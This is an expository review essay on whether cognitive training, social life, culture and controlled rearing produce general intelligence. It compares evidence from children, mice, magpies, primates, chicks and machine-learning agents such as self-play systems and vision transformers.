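*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants in total. These covered memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Before any correction, the average far transfer for each kind of training was between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.02 when the paper compared trained people only with people who had done another activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

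Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from cognitive training doesn't exist, and that the occasional positive trial is due to chance. To show how chance can mislead, they describe 30 simulated studies sampled from a population with a true correlation of 0.33. The correlations in these studies ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 11 were not statistically significant. A reader could easily have invented reasons for the differences, such as a stronger effect in large organisations, but the computer had assigned such details at random.

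There is strong evidence that ordinary training programmes don't noticeably raise intelligence soon after they end. The evidence is less conclusive about effects that take longer to develop, because most trials tested people immediately or within a few months.

### A trial that waited a year

In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) followed 572 first-graders in Mainz, Germany. They randomly assigned 15 classes to memory training and 16 to ordinary lessons. For five weeks, children in the training classes spent about half an hour each school day on computer exercises that became harder as they improved. The exercises replaced 25 mathematics or German lessons, so any benefit had to outweigh the loss of that teaching.

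The trained children's working memory improved immediately and stayed better. Four to five weeks after the training, nothing else had improved significantly. After six months, the trained children were ahead in geometry and on Raven's test, a set of visual pattern puzzles used to measure reasoning. After 12 to 13 months, they were also better at holding back impulsive responses. These later advantages were mostly between 0.24 and 0.38 standard deviations. Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school.

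Berger and colleagues explain the delay with the idea from economics that skills help produce further skills. A child who can keep more in mind learns slightly more from each geometry lesson. The benefit is too small to detect after a month, but it accumulates over a year. The theory of van der Maas and colleagues, in which abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, would predict a similar pattern.

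This is a better test of far transfer than most, because the sample was large, only about 7% of the children dropped out, and the children didn't know that they were part of an experiment. The researchers also didn't tell parents which group their child was in. But the teachers supervised the training, so they knew which classes had received it. Since one teacher taught each class almost all its subjects, a change in that teacher's expectations or methods could also have had effects that grew over the year. Repeating the study with different teachers taking over the classes after the training would help to rule this out. The figure for secondary schools also depends on a survey with answers for only 393 of the children.

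### Why might mice benefit more than people?

Some of the difference is probably due to sample size. Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment with 20 participants per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. With 14 mice per group, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 1.1. A smaller effect can still reach significance in such an experiment, but usually only when chance has exaggerated it. The true benefit in mice is therefore probably smaller than 0.94. Two experiments found a benefit, which makes pure chance a less plausible explanation, but both came from the same laboratory.

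The tests also measured different things. The mice were scored on how quickly they learned new tasks, whereas people in training trials are usually tested on what they can already do. If better working memory mainly speeds up learning, mice would show the benefit at once, and people would show it only after they had learned something new. This would reconcile the mouse experiments with the delayed improvement in Mainz. Researchers could test this explanation by giving adults memory training and then measuring how fast they learn several unfamiliar subjects.

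Another possibility is that the mice had more to gain from practice than people do. In Wass and colleagues' experiments, each mouse lived alone in a standard plastic cage, so working through two mazes full of food may have been by far the most demanding thing it had ever done. Schoolchildren and adults already use working memory all day, so a few extra hours of practice add little.

Age seems less important. Light found no difference between mice that began training before puberty and those that began as young adults, although developers of training programmes often hope that young brains will benefit most. Sala and colleagues likewise found no far transfer in children, adults or older people after their corrections, but age affected how much people improved on other memory tasks.

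Training programmes may also be too narrow. Artificial neural networks learned general methods only after training on thousands of tasks, whereas the Mainz programme had ten kinds of exercise, eight of which involved visual memory. This is only an analogy, and Gobet and Sala's results count somewhat against it, since music and video games require quite different skills from memory exercises and didn't produce far transfer either.

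*A multi-faceted role of dual-state dopamine signaling in working memory, attentional control* (2023), a later review from the laboratory that trained the mice, reports that mental exercise imposed in experiments has at best "small and transient benefits" for traits like intelligence in people. It also mentions some large studies with better results, a few of them lasting more than a year. The review contrasts these exercises with much broader changes in a child's life, such as adoption from a poor home into a better-off one, which can greatly raise intelligence test scores. Adoption may change a child's schooling, conversation, food and safety all at once and for years, so it is a far stronger treatment than a course of memory exercises, but it is also much harder to tell which of these changes raises the scores.

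### Richer cages and human homes

Researchers can give laboratory rodents a broader upbringing through environmental enrichment, which means housing them in larger cages with companions, objects to explore and often a running wheel. Like adoption, this has the drawback of changing many things at once. A rat from such a cage may find the platform in a pool of water quickly because it learns faster, because it swims better or because it is less afraid of the water.

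Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without raising their g, which suggests that fear and learning ability can be separated. Mice in Matzel's second comparison group had regular access to an unfamiliar maze for 12 days and gained no significant advantage over mice that stayed in their cages, so a little novelty is probably not enough. We can't infer much from this about growing up in an enriched cage, which lasts longer and offers far more to do. A convincing test of enrichment would use several dissimilar tasks, including some that require little movement, and would measure fear and activity separately.

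Results from apes raised by people are even harder to interpret. These apes get unfamiliar objects, constant attention and long practice at communicating with humans, who later test them. If such an ape follows a pointing finger better than others do, it may understand people better without being better at solving problems in general. When human-raised apes are compared with apes from bare enclosures, which may have missed experiences that wild apes get from their mothers, a difference could mean that human company raised one group's ability or that captivity lowered the other's. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare human-raised apes with apes raised by their own mothers in rich surroundings, and both groups would need to know their testers equally well.

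### What a long childhood might provide

Large brains use a lot of energy, and a young animal has to grow one before it is good at finding food. One proposed solution is that parents supply the energy by feeding their young for months or years. The young can then grow a brain they could not have supported by themselves, and they have time to explore and make mistakes without starving.

The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that food from parents could provide the energy needed for large brains to evolve, even if the young learned nothing useful while being fed. The second is about learning within a lifetime, and predicts that well-fed young will become less capable adults if they have little chance to explore. Comparing species can support the first claim by showing that animals fed for longer have larger brains, although such animals may also live longer or in more complex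 groups. Testing the second requires an experiment in which all the young get the same food but only some can explore.

What a learner discovers while exploring can be useful later, even if it has no immediate use. Carvalho and Lampinen give the example of someone who notices a café just off the path while walking to the music school. In experiments in simulated worlds, people seemed to rehearse such detours in advance and remember the results, so they could later reach the new goal without stopping to work out a route. The advantage appeared only in large worlds, because working out a route in a small one takes so little effort that rehearsal makes no visible difference. Similarly, a long childhood may be more useful to an animal with a large and complicated range than to one with a simple habitat.

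Very young monkeys could learn which of two objects hid food, but they hardly got better at learning new pairs with practice. Early practice may therefore do little to improve the ability to learn until the brain is mature enough to benefit from it.

### The order in which machines learn

Developers control everything a neural network is trained on, including the order of the examples. An order that runs from easy to hard is called a curriculum. Developers could test whether order matters by training identical networks on the same examples in different orders.

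Language models usually learn to predict text before they are trained with reinforcement learning. This order may help explain why training a language model in a single simulated shop improved its performance in other software, while AlphaZero learned nothing beyond its own game. The language model already had broad knowledge that it could connect its new skills to. But the two systems also differ in design, size and training data, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the order contributed.

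The results from the children in Mainz suggest that such an experiment should measure how quickly each network learns something new, as well as how well it performs when training ends. Two networks could score the same after an early stage of training but gain very different amounts from the next. Similarly, in the simulation that combined evolution with learning, evolved networks started out no better than others but learned about ten times faster. The experimenters would also have to keep testing for long enough, because a small transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input can appear early in training and later fade.

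## Do social life and culture produce general ability?

A young animal in a group has rivals to outwit, companions to keep track of and skilled adults to copy. Competing and forming alliances might favour intelligent individuals, so that social species evolve more capable brains. Dealing with many companions might also develop an animal's abilities within its lifetime. Or the group might only pass on skills, which would make its members capable without making them better at solving new problems alone.

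Suppose someone moved a newly hatched bird from a small group to a large one. If social life affects ability only through evolution, the move should not change the bird's ability. If living with others develops ability, the bird should become better at solving unfamiliar problems. If culture supplies the skills, the bird should learn the skills its new companions have, but might gain nothing else.

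### Rivals, allies and brain size

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of social life drove the evolution of intelligence. These demands grow quickly with group size if an animal keeps track of how its companions get on with one another. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225.

Much of the early evidence came from brain size. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates living in larger groups have a larger neocortex compared with the rest of the brain, and that the amount of fruit in their diet made no difference. Alex DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that later studies of mating systems contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both teams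 thought their result supported the hypothesis, which was possible only because "socially complex" could describe either mating system.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used a much larger sample of primates and accounted for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but several measures of social life, including group size, did not predict brain size. The lemur experiments on self-control had a similar result.

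Fruit could matter because finding it and getting through its skin may take more intelligence than eating leaves. Fruit is also richer food, so it may simply supply the energy for a large brain, but that wouldn't explain what the intelligence was for.

Diet and social life are also hard to separate. In *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien told the World Economic Forum that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) found that most social and ecological variables in primates belong to a single statistical component. When two possible causes vary together, which one appears to matter can depend on the species and measures researchers include.

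This may be why reviewers still disagree. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara describe substantial evidence that ecology is the better explanation. But in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) combined 584 results from 103 studies and found support for the social explanation, both between and within species. Averaging many studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't separate the effects of social life from those of diet if the original studies didn't.

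Even where social life improves cognition, whether through rivalry or cooperation, it may improve only social skills. Burkart and colleagues point out that hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes on social problems but show no sign of unusual ability elsewhere. Marmosets and their close relatives outperform capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social problems but do worse on physical ones.

Group size may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford argue in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution* that biologists have overlooked rivals from outside the group, which compete for the same resources and affect even solitary animals. If they are right, a small group surrounded by hostile neighbours could face harder social problems than a large, isolated one. To test this, researchers would have to count both group members and encounters with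 outsiders.

### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparing individuals of one species avoids many of these difficulties. Western Australian magpies live in stable groups on fixed territories. For *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness in Australian magpies* (2018), Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested 56 wild adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds.

Each bird did four tasks for a reward of cheese. It had to reach into the open end of a transparent tube without pecking the wall, learn which of two shades of blue marked the food, learn the new shade when the researchers switched them, and remember which of eight covered holes contained food. Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks. Two weeks later, the researchers repeated the tests with equipment that looked different but worked in the same way, and the two sets of scores were closely correlated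 (0.81 to 0.98).

One component explained 64.6% of the variance in the adults' scores. With four tests, that implies an average correlation of about 0.53, almost three times Poirier's average for animals. The tests may have been unusually reliable, which would reveal a general ability that noisier tests hide. But two of the four tasks used the same apparatus, and none involved other birds. Researchers rarely include social tasks when they test animals other than primates, as Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*.

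Ashton and colleagues also tested young magpies repeatedly after they left the nest.

| Age after leaving the nest | Variance explained by one component | Did birds from larger groups do better? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | No general component found | No |
| 200 days | Over 64% (15 birds) | Yes |
| 300 days | Over 80% (10 birds) | Yes |

If living in a larger group improves a bird's ability over its life, the effect of group size should appear gradually, as it did here. Van der Maas and colleagues' theory that abilities strengthen one another also predicts that the component would grow. However, the samples are very small, and scores at 100 days may have been less reliable because the birds had only just begun to feed themselves.

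Ashton and colleagues found little sign that birds in larger groups scored higher because they lived in better places or were better fed. Scores weren't related to body size, and group size wasn't related to how much food the young received. The researchers also never saw a ringed bird change groups, so intelligent birds probably weren't choosing to live together. Motivation is harder to rule out. If birds in large groups compete more for food, they may try harder to get cheese, and this competition would affect young birds more as adults stopped feeding them. The researchers measured how well the birds foraged, but not how much each would eat when food was unlimited. Because birds in the same group share a territory, there were only 14 independent groups to compare, not 56 independent birds.

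Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies*, tested more young birds on one of the tasks, learning which shade marked the food. Birds from larger groups learned faster at 300 days, but not at 100 or 200. This partly repeats the earlier result, though only 15 birds took the last test.

The same experiment is also relevant to evolution. Ashton and colleagues had found that females with higher scores raised more young, even after accounting for group size. Natural selection can act on such an advantage only if the young inherit some of the ability. Speechley and colleagues found almost no resemblance between mothers and their young, though their 300-day estimate used results from only 12 mothers. For now, the magpie studies are better evidence that social life develops ability within a lifetime than that it causes ability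 to evolve.

The effect may be narrower in other animals. In *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024) found that Japanese macaques with a more central place in the grooming network were better at holding back an impulse, but not at the other tasks. Their self-control may have come first and made them better companions. Moving young animals between groups of different sizes could settle the direction of cause, but Ashton and colleagues think the practical and ethical obstacles to doing this in the wild may be nearly insurmountable.

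### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Burkart and colleagues begin their own explanation of general intelligence with its disadvantages. Almost any animal would benefit from remembering better which food it has already eaten or from recognising the traces of a predator, yet most species haven't evolved large brains. A large brain uses a lot of energy, slows an animal's growth and doesn't come with ready-made skills. An animal that experiments alone seldom discovers anything useful, and it may get injured or poisoned. Even if it does invent something, its young inherit its ability to invent but not the invention itself.

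According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, general intelligence evolves where the young can learn skills reliably from others. A young animal that stays near experienced adults sees what they eat and where they look for it, so it spends its time exploring things that are likely to be useful. It doesn't have to copy their movements exactly. Burkart and colleagues define social learning broadly, to include any way other animals guide what a learner pays attention to and practises.

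A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose some extra brain tissue costs an animal $c$ and leads to a useful skill with probability $p$, and the skill is worth $b$. Natural selection favours the extra tissue if

$$p\,b > c$$

Suppose the brain needed to learn a skill lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and the skill raises it by 10. A solitary animal with a 5% chance of discovering the skill gains 0.5 units on average, which is less than it loses by having the brain. A social animal has a 30% chance because it can watch others, so it gains 3 units on average, which is more than it loses.

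Unpredictable conditions raise $b$ by making flexible skills more valuable, while social learning raises $p$, so the hypothesis doesn't compete directly with the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

Burkart and colleagues' main evidence is that birds and primates that invent more behaviours also learn more from one another and tend to have larger brains. The hypothesis predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that animals use the same general ability to solve problems and to learn from others, so species with more of it do more of both, whichever came first.

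Burkart and colleagues also use culture to explain why modern humans could outperform Neanderthals, whose brains were larger. Modern humans lived in larger groups, so each person had more people to learn from. This is more about how many skills people could learn than about how their ability evolved, since a person with the same brain could know far more in a large, well-connected population.

### Children and apes

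Human children depend on culture more than any other young animal. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether this dependence comes with special abilities. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were old enough to talk but too young for school to have had much influence.

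On physical problems, which involved space, quantities and causes, children and chimpanzees both chose correctly in about 68% of trials, and orangutans in about 59%. The social problems involved learning a solution by watching someone, understanding gestures, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do. On these, the children were right in about 74% of trials and both ape species in 33% to 36%. Species accounted for 14% of the variance in physical scores and 72% in social scores.

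Children and chimpanzees had equal average scores on the physical tasks, but each group did better on some of them. Children were better at following an object through hidden moves and at judging causes before acting. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities, using a stick to reach something, and keeping track of food when its container changed places.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what makes human adults so capable. They call this the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", a name Burkart and colleagues also use for their explanation of how general intelligence could evolve in many species. Herrmann and colleagues, however, argue that people have a specialised social ability rather than simply more general intelligence.

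The social tasks probably exaggerate the difference. The experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A parent also sat with each child, and a year of using language may have helped the children understand gestures. The comparison would be fairer if each learner watched a demonstrator of its own species, at least for the tasks that involve copying a solution.

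The distinction between physical and social ability is also less clear in apes than in people. Blackburn and colleagues report that a later analysis of the same data found three groups of tasks in the children: spatial, physical and social. In chimpanzees, the tasks about quantities, causes and communication formed one group, and only the spatial tasks were separate. This may be because chimpanzees handle communication much as they handle other problems, while children already have something more specialised for it.

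### Does the octopus refute the hypothesis?

Octopuses seem to have become flexible without culture. The generations never meet, so a young octopus can't learn from its parents. Burkart and colleagues accept that octopuses appear to be an exception. Some mustelids, the family that includes weasels and badgers, also appear to be exceptions. They leave home very young and then live alone, but still show signs of strong cognitive performance.

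So far, octopuses are good evidence for flexible learning in a solitary animal, but weaker evidence for general intelligence. They use tools, play and recognise people, which would be hard to explain if all their behaviour were fixed, but this doesn't show that these behaviours all depend on the same ability. Burkart and colleagues want researchers to give octopuses a wide range of tests to find out whether they have general intelligence or several specialised abilities.

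Burkart and colleagues also defend their hypothesis by saying that it only applies when everything else is equal. Social learning makes intelligence easier to evolve, but intelligence could also evolve without it if exploring alone were unusually rewarding or safe. In the earlier example, a solitary animal with a 5% chance of discovering a skill would still benefit from extra brain tissue if the skill were worth 30 instead of 10. Octopuses have many predators, so safety seems unlikely to explain their intelligence. High rewards are more plausible, because an animal with eight flexible arms can use a new idea in many ways.

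This defence is reasonable but could protect the hypothesis from any counterexample. Researchers could test it by measuring the rewards of exploration separately, for example by recording how much extra food solitary animals get from new techniques. If flexible solitary species gain no more from exploring than inflexible ones, the defence fails.

In a 1992 experiment that Burkart and colleagues cite, octopuses seemed to learn by imitating one another, which is surprising for an animal that lives alone. They may have been using an ordinary ability to learn about moving objects. If so, some animals can learn from others without an ability that evolved specifically for that, and the link between social learning and invention in birds and primates is weaker evidence that social learning came first.

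### Competition between learning machines

In machines, competition can supply training tasks that grow harder as the learner improves. A program that nearly always wins learns little from another win, because the result is almost certain in advance. If it wins with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the sides are equal and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. In self-play, which is how AlphaZero learned, a program plays against a copy of itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the games stay informative.

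In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used competition to train agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no reward for using them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, which led the seekers to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to reach a shelter, and the hiders began locking the boxes as well in response.

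The researchers then tested whether these skills helped with five other tasks, including remembering objects and building to a plan. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned three of the tasks slightly better than agents without that training. They could build a shelter in the game but had trouble reusing the skill elsewhere. Competition had made the problems harder but not very different, much as AlphaZero, when learning chess, faced stronger opponents in the same game. DeepMind's XLand agents, which also competed, transferred their skills more widely, but they had trained on a huge range of games.

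Self-play has more to build on in a language model, which already knows many subjects. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. If the model solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, it receives this reward for having set it:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

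A problem that the model solves one time in four gets a reward of 0.75, while an impossible problem or one that the model always solves gets none. This rewards the model for setting problems close to the limit of its ability. It improved at both mathematics and programming, although the method used no problems written by people.

SPIRAL, another project from 2025, had language models play simple games against themselves, including a small version of poker. The researchers reported better scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and suggested that habits such as working through cases carried over from the games. This is much further transfer than hide-and-seek produced. However, another group found that year that some models from the Qwen family, which SPIRAL also used, improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. Reinforcement learning may sometimes bring out what a model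 already learned from text. A convincing test would compare self-play with equally long training on uninformative rewards, in several families of models.

### Learning from a demonstrator

A machine can also learn to learn from others. In 2023, DeepMind researchers led by Avishkar Bhoopchand trained agents in simulated landscapes where they had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. An agent could discover the order by trial and error, but sometimes a demonstrator was present that took the correct route. The agents learned to follow the demonstrator and to repeat the route after it had gone. They could do this in unfamiliar landscapes and with a human demonstrator, even though their training included no human behaviour.

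The demonstrator had to disappear during some of the training, because an agent that always has someone to follow can earn its rewards without remembering anything. Young animals may similarly be able to stay with a skilled adult without learning what the adult does, though we can't tell from the agents whether animals solve this problem in the same way.

These agents had no built-in mechanism for imitation and learned to copy because copying earned rewards. This makes it more plausible that an octopus could use general abilities to learn from another octopus. But the agents copied only routes, so their ability was general across landscapes and not across kinds of skill.

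A language model can also learn a lot from a demonstrator, as DeepSeek's smaller models did from a large model's solutions. In the terms of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the solutions made a given amount of capacity more likely to turn into a useful skill.

### Do language models inherit human culture?

Text describes methods that people took thousands of years to develop, including arithmetic, logic and experimental science. A language model can learn these methods without rediscovering them. On this view, language models are general mainly because they learn from human culture, and their size and architecture matter because they let a model learn more of it.

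The contrast between AlphaZero, which learned without human games, and models trained on text supports this view, which would also explain why Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor in language models "achievement". A model that has learned many skills will do well on many tests, whether or not it can do a task for which the culture it learned from has no method.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Chimpanzees raised among people don't acquire most of human culture, and smaller language models gain much less than larger ones from the same text. Evo2, a model trained on DNA instead of human writing, could infer simple rules from examples in its input. The ability to learn from examples therefore doesn't require culture, although the knowledge that makes it useful across many subjects probably does.

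A language model also learns from culture differently than a child does. Adults adjust what they show a child to what the child can already do, and the child can try something and see how the adults react. In pre-training, a model learns mostly from finished text that nobody wrote for it. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise, but the feedback is often only a score for its final answer.

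Researchers could separate inherited skills from the ability to develop new ones by removing everything about one subject, such as a branch of mathematics, from a model's training text. They could then measure how many examples the trained model needs to learn that subject and whether it can work out any of the methods by itself. If the model learned the subject quickly, it would have gained more from human culture than a collection of skills. If it did no better than a model trained on much narrower text, most of its apparent generality would come from skills people had already written down.

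## Do animals and machines learn the same things from the same experience?

Language models learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, while a young crow has only its own experience and what it picks up from its companions. If one solves a problem and the other fails, they may learn in different ways, or they may just have had different things to learn from. Researchers have to give an animal and a machine the same experience and then the same test to find out which.

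Giving a machine the same experience as an animal is very hard with most animals, because they see too much before anyone can test them. Newborn chicks are a useful exception. They can walk on their first day and survive without a parent, so they suit controlled rearing, in which the experimenter determines everything a newborn animal experiences. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has raised chicks this way and built machine versions of the same experiments.

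### Chicks that had seen only one object

In 2013 Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on something they see soon after hatching, normally their mother: they become attached to it and try to stay near it. These chicks imprinted on the virtual object.

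In the second week, Wood tested whether the chicks could recognise the object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. One screen showed the chick's own object and the other an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen its own object in the first week. It therefore usually matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, so a chick that had only memorised a picture would tend to choose it.

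*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on objects seen from familiar angles and 69% on objects seen from new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Wood originally concluded that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

### Artificial agents in the same chamber

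Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, copied the chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 artificial agents in it. Each agent saw through a camera and could move forwards or backwards and turn. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards from one of three programs that measured how novel its surroundings looked. It received no reward for approaching the object. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and gave the agents the chicks' tests.

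| Measure | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, probably because it looked more like the training images. Most chicks ended up behaving alike, but the agents differed greatly from one another, even though they had the same design and trained in the same chamber.

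Some of this gap is due to motivation. The test measures what an agent approaches, so an agent that could recognise its object but had no tendency to go near it would fail. Rewards for novelty are an odd way to produce that tendency, since an imprinted chick seeks out what is familiar. Agents given one type of reward spent 67% of their time near the object in the blank-screen test, while agents given another spent 50%, which is chance.

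Motivation can't explain the whole gap, though. Only 5% of the agents recognised the object from new angles. Even if all of these had imprinted, they would make up about 14% of the agents that imprinted, far below the chicks' 87%.

### Networks that learn from the order of images

Before the experiment with agents, Lee and colleagues tested whether the chamber provides enough visual information to learn from. They moved a camera at random through the virtual chamber, kept 10,000 images for each way of raising the chicks, and trained networks on these images without labels. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using a network's internal activity. The classifier was trained on labelled images from some angles and tested on images from others. The best networks did about as well as the chicks, even when the labelled images covered only one range of angles.

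Pak and colleagues take this as a sign that their agents could see well enough and that the problem was in memory, decision-making or action. This may be partly right, but the agents' visual system had two convolutional layers, while the networks in the earlier experiment had 18 layers, so poor vision could also have held the agents back.

Lee and colleagues' networks learned from separate images, some of them by matching altered copies of the same image. Animals can also learn from the order in which they see things, because two views a fraction of a second apart usually show the same object. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers to use this clue. For each image $t$, the loss was

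$$\text{loss}_t = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\, z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\, z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\, z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the image inside the network, "sim" measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The top of the fraction contains the next two images, which together with the current one cover about 300 milliseconds.

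Suppose the network compares an image with the next two images and with 100 others. If it represents them all identically, with a similarity of 1, the loss is 3.93. If the next two keep a similarity of 1 and the others drop to 0, the loss falls to 2.05. The network therefore learns to give successive views similar representations and to keep other views apart, even though nothing in the formula refers to objects.

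Transformers with three or more layers matched or beat the chicks' scores. Convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, scored 7.3 percentage points higher than these transformers when trained with the same kind of loss. This spatial assumption therefore seems to help, but a network can match the chicks without it.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also compared which angles were hard for the chicks and for the networks. Nearly all the networks that learned from image order had a pattern of scores across the 12 ranges of angles that was at least as close to the chicks' average as a typical chick's was. This is better evidence of similar learning than an equal overall score, because two learners can reach the same score by succeeding at different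 angles.

### How close did the networks really come?

The classifier makes these results hard to interpret, because it learns from labelled images of both objects, while a chick has seen only one object and gets no labels. Networks with random parameters show how much the classifier can do by itself.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from image order | 52.5% | 77.2% |
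| 10 layers, learning from altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies | 76.1% | about 80% |

The 34-layer network recognised objects from new angles better than the chicks did, even before it had learned anything from the chamber, so a score above the chicks' is not enough to show that a network learned to recognise objects as they did. The 4-layer network is much better evidence, since it started near chance and improved by almost 25 points.

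Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained an extra part of each network to reconstruct images of the imprinted object, then checked whether it reconstructed that object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. It did so in the convolutional network and in three of the four transformers, but the difference was small. Based on the published statistics, if someone picked one image of each object at random, the imprinted object would have the smaller error only about 55% to 57% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with the chicks' 69%, because a chick has 20 minutes to look at both screens and can combine many glimpses. Still, the test doesn't show that the networks recognise the object as reliably as chicks do.

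Researchers also helped select what the networks saw. In the 2024 study, a program kept the camera pointed at the object as the camera crossed the chamber, and Lee and colleagues removed images that didn't contain the object. A chick has to keep its own eyes on the object, and imprinting motivates it to do so. Part of the chick's inherited advantage may be a tendency to collect good training data.

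It is also unclear which learner needs more data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about ten images per second and sleeps half the time, which gives about 3 million images in a week. Each of their networks trained on at most 80,000 different images but went through them 100 times, for up to 8 million viewings. If repeated viewings count, the networks used more data than the chicks.

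Pandey and colleagues now reject Wood's original conclusion. They argue that chicks need only a general ability to learn from images over time, because that is enough to learn the task from what the chicks saw. This removes the main reason for assuming that chicks inherit object recognition, but doesn't rule it out. Chicks could also inherit part of object recognition and learn the rest. The experiments also don't explain why almost all chicks turned what they had seen into reliable behaviour, while most of the 2023 agents did not.

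The chicks' failures can also help show whether networks learn as chicks do, because networks that do should fail under the same conditions. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with one virtual object recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also fail to recognise their object from new angles if it moved too fast or jerkily while they were learning it.

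### Learning before birth

The chicks had some visual training before they saw anything, because waves of activity spread across an animal's retina while its eyes are developing. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings based on chicks. They trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of the simulated waves, using the same kind of learning from the order of images.

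Training gave the networks three features of newborn visual systems. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of a line, later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour, and each layer tended to draw on a larger part of the image than the previous layer. More training images made these features stronger. The preference for shape is perhaps the least surprising, because a wave has an outline but no colours.

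If real brains develop in a similar way, an ability can be present at birth and still come from learning. The genes would contribute indirectly, by building an eye that produces useful training data. The simulation shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in chicks. Experimenters could test it by disrupting the waves before hatching and then checking how well the chicks recognise objects.

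### Nine hundred tasks from animal research

Object recognition is a single skill, so these experiments can't show whether animals and machines become equally general. The Animal-AI Environment covers many more skills but doesn't match the learners' earlier experience. It is a simulated arena where an agent collects objects that stand for food and avoids others that stand for things like electric shocks (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023, *The Animal-AI Environment*). The agent usually loses a little reward with every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

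The environment has 300 tasks divided into ten levels, and each task has three versions. The easiest level has food in an open arena, and others involve hidden food, comparing quantities, or pushing the right block to get food without knocking it into a danger zone.

Developers first entered agents in a competition built on these tasks, which they had not seen beforehand. Voudouris and colleagues later tested four more agents and worked out where each would have placed out of 64.

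| Agent | Training steps | Practised on the test tasks? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr (a customised form of PPO) | 70 million | No | 1 |
| ironbar (a customised form of PPO) | 20 million | No | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million | Yes | 25 |
| Hand-written rules | None | No | 27 |
| Random movements | None | No | 60 |
| Standard PPO | 25 million | Yes | 61 |

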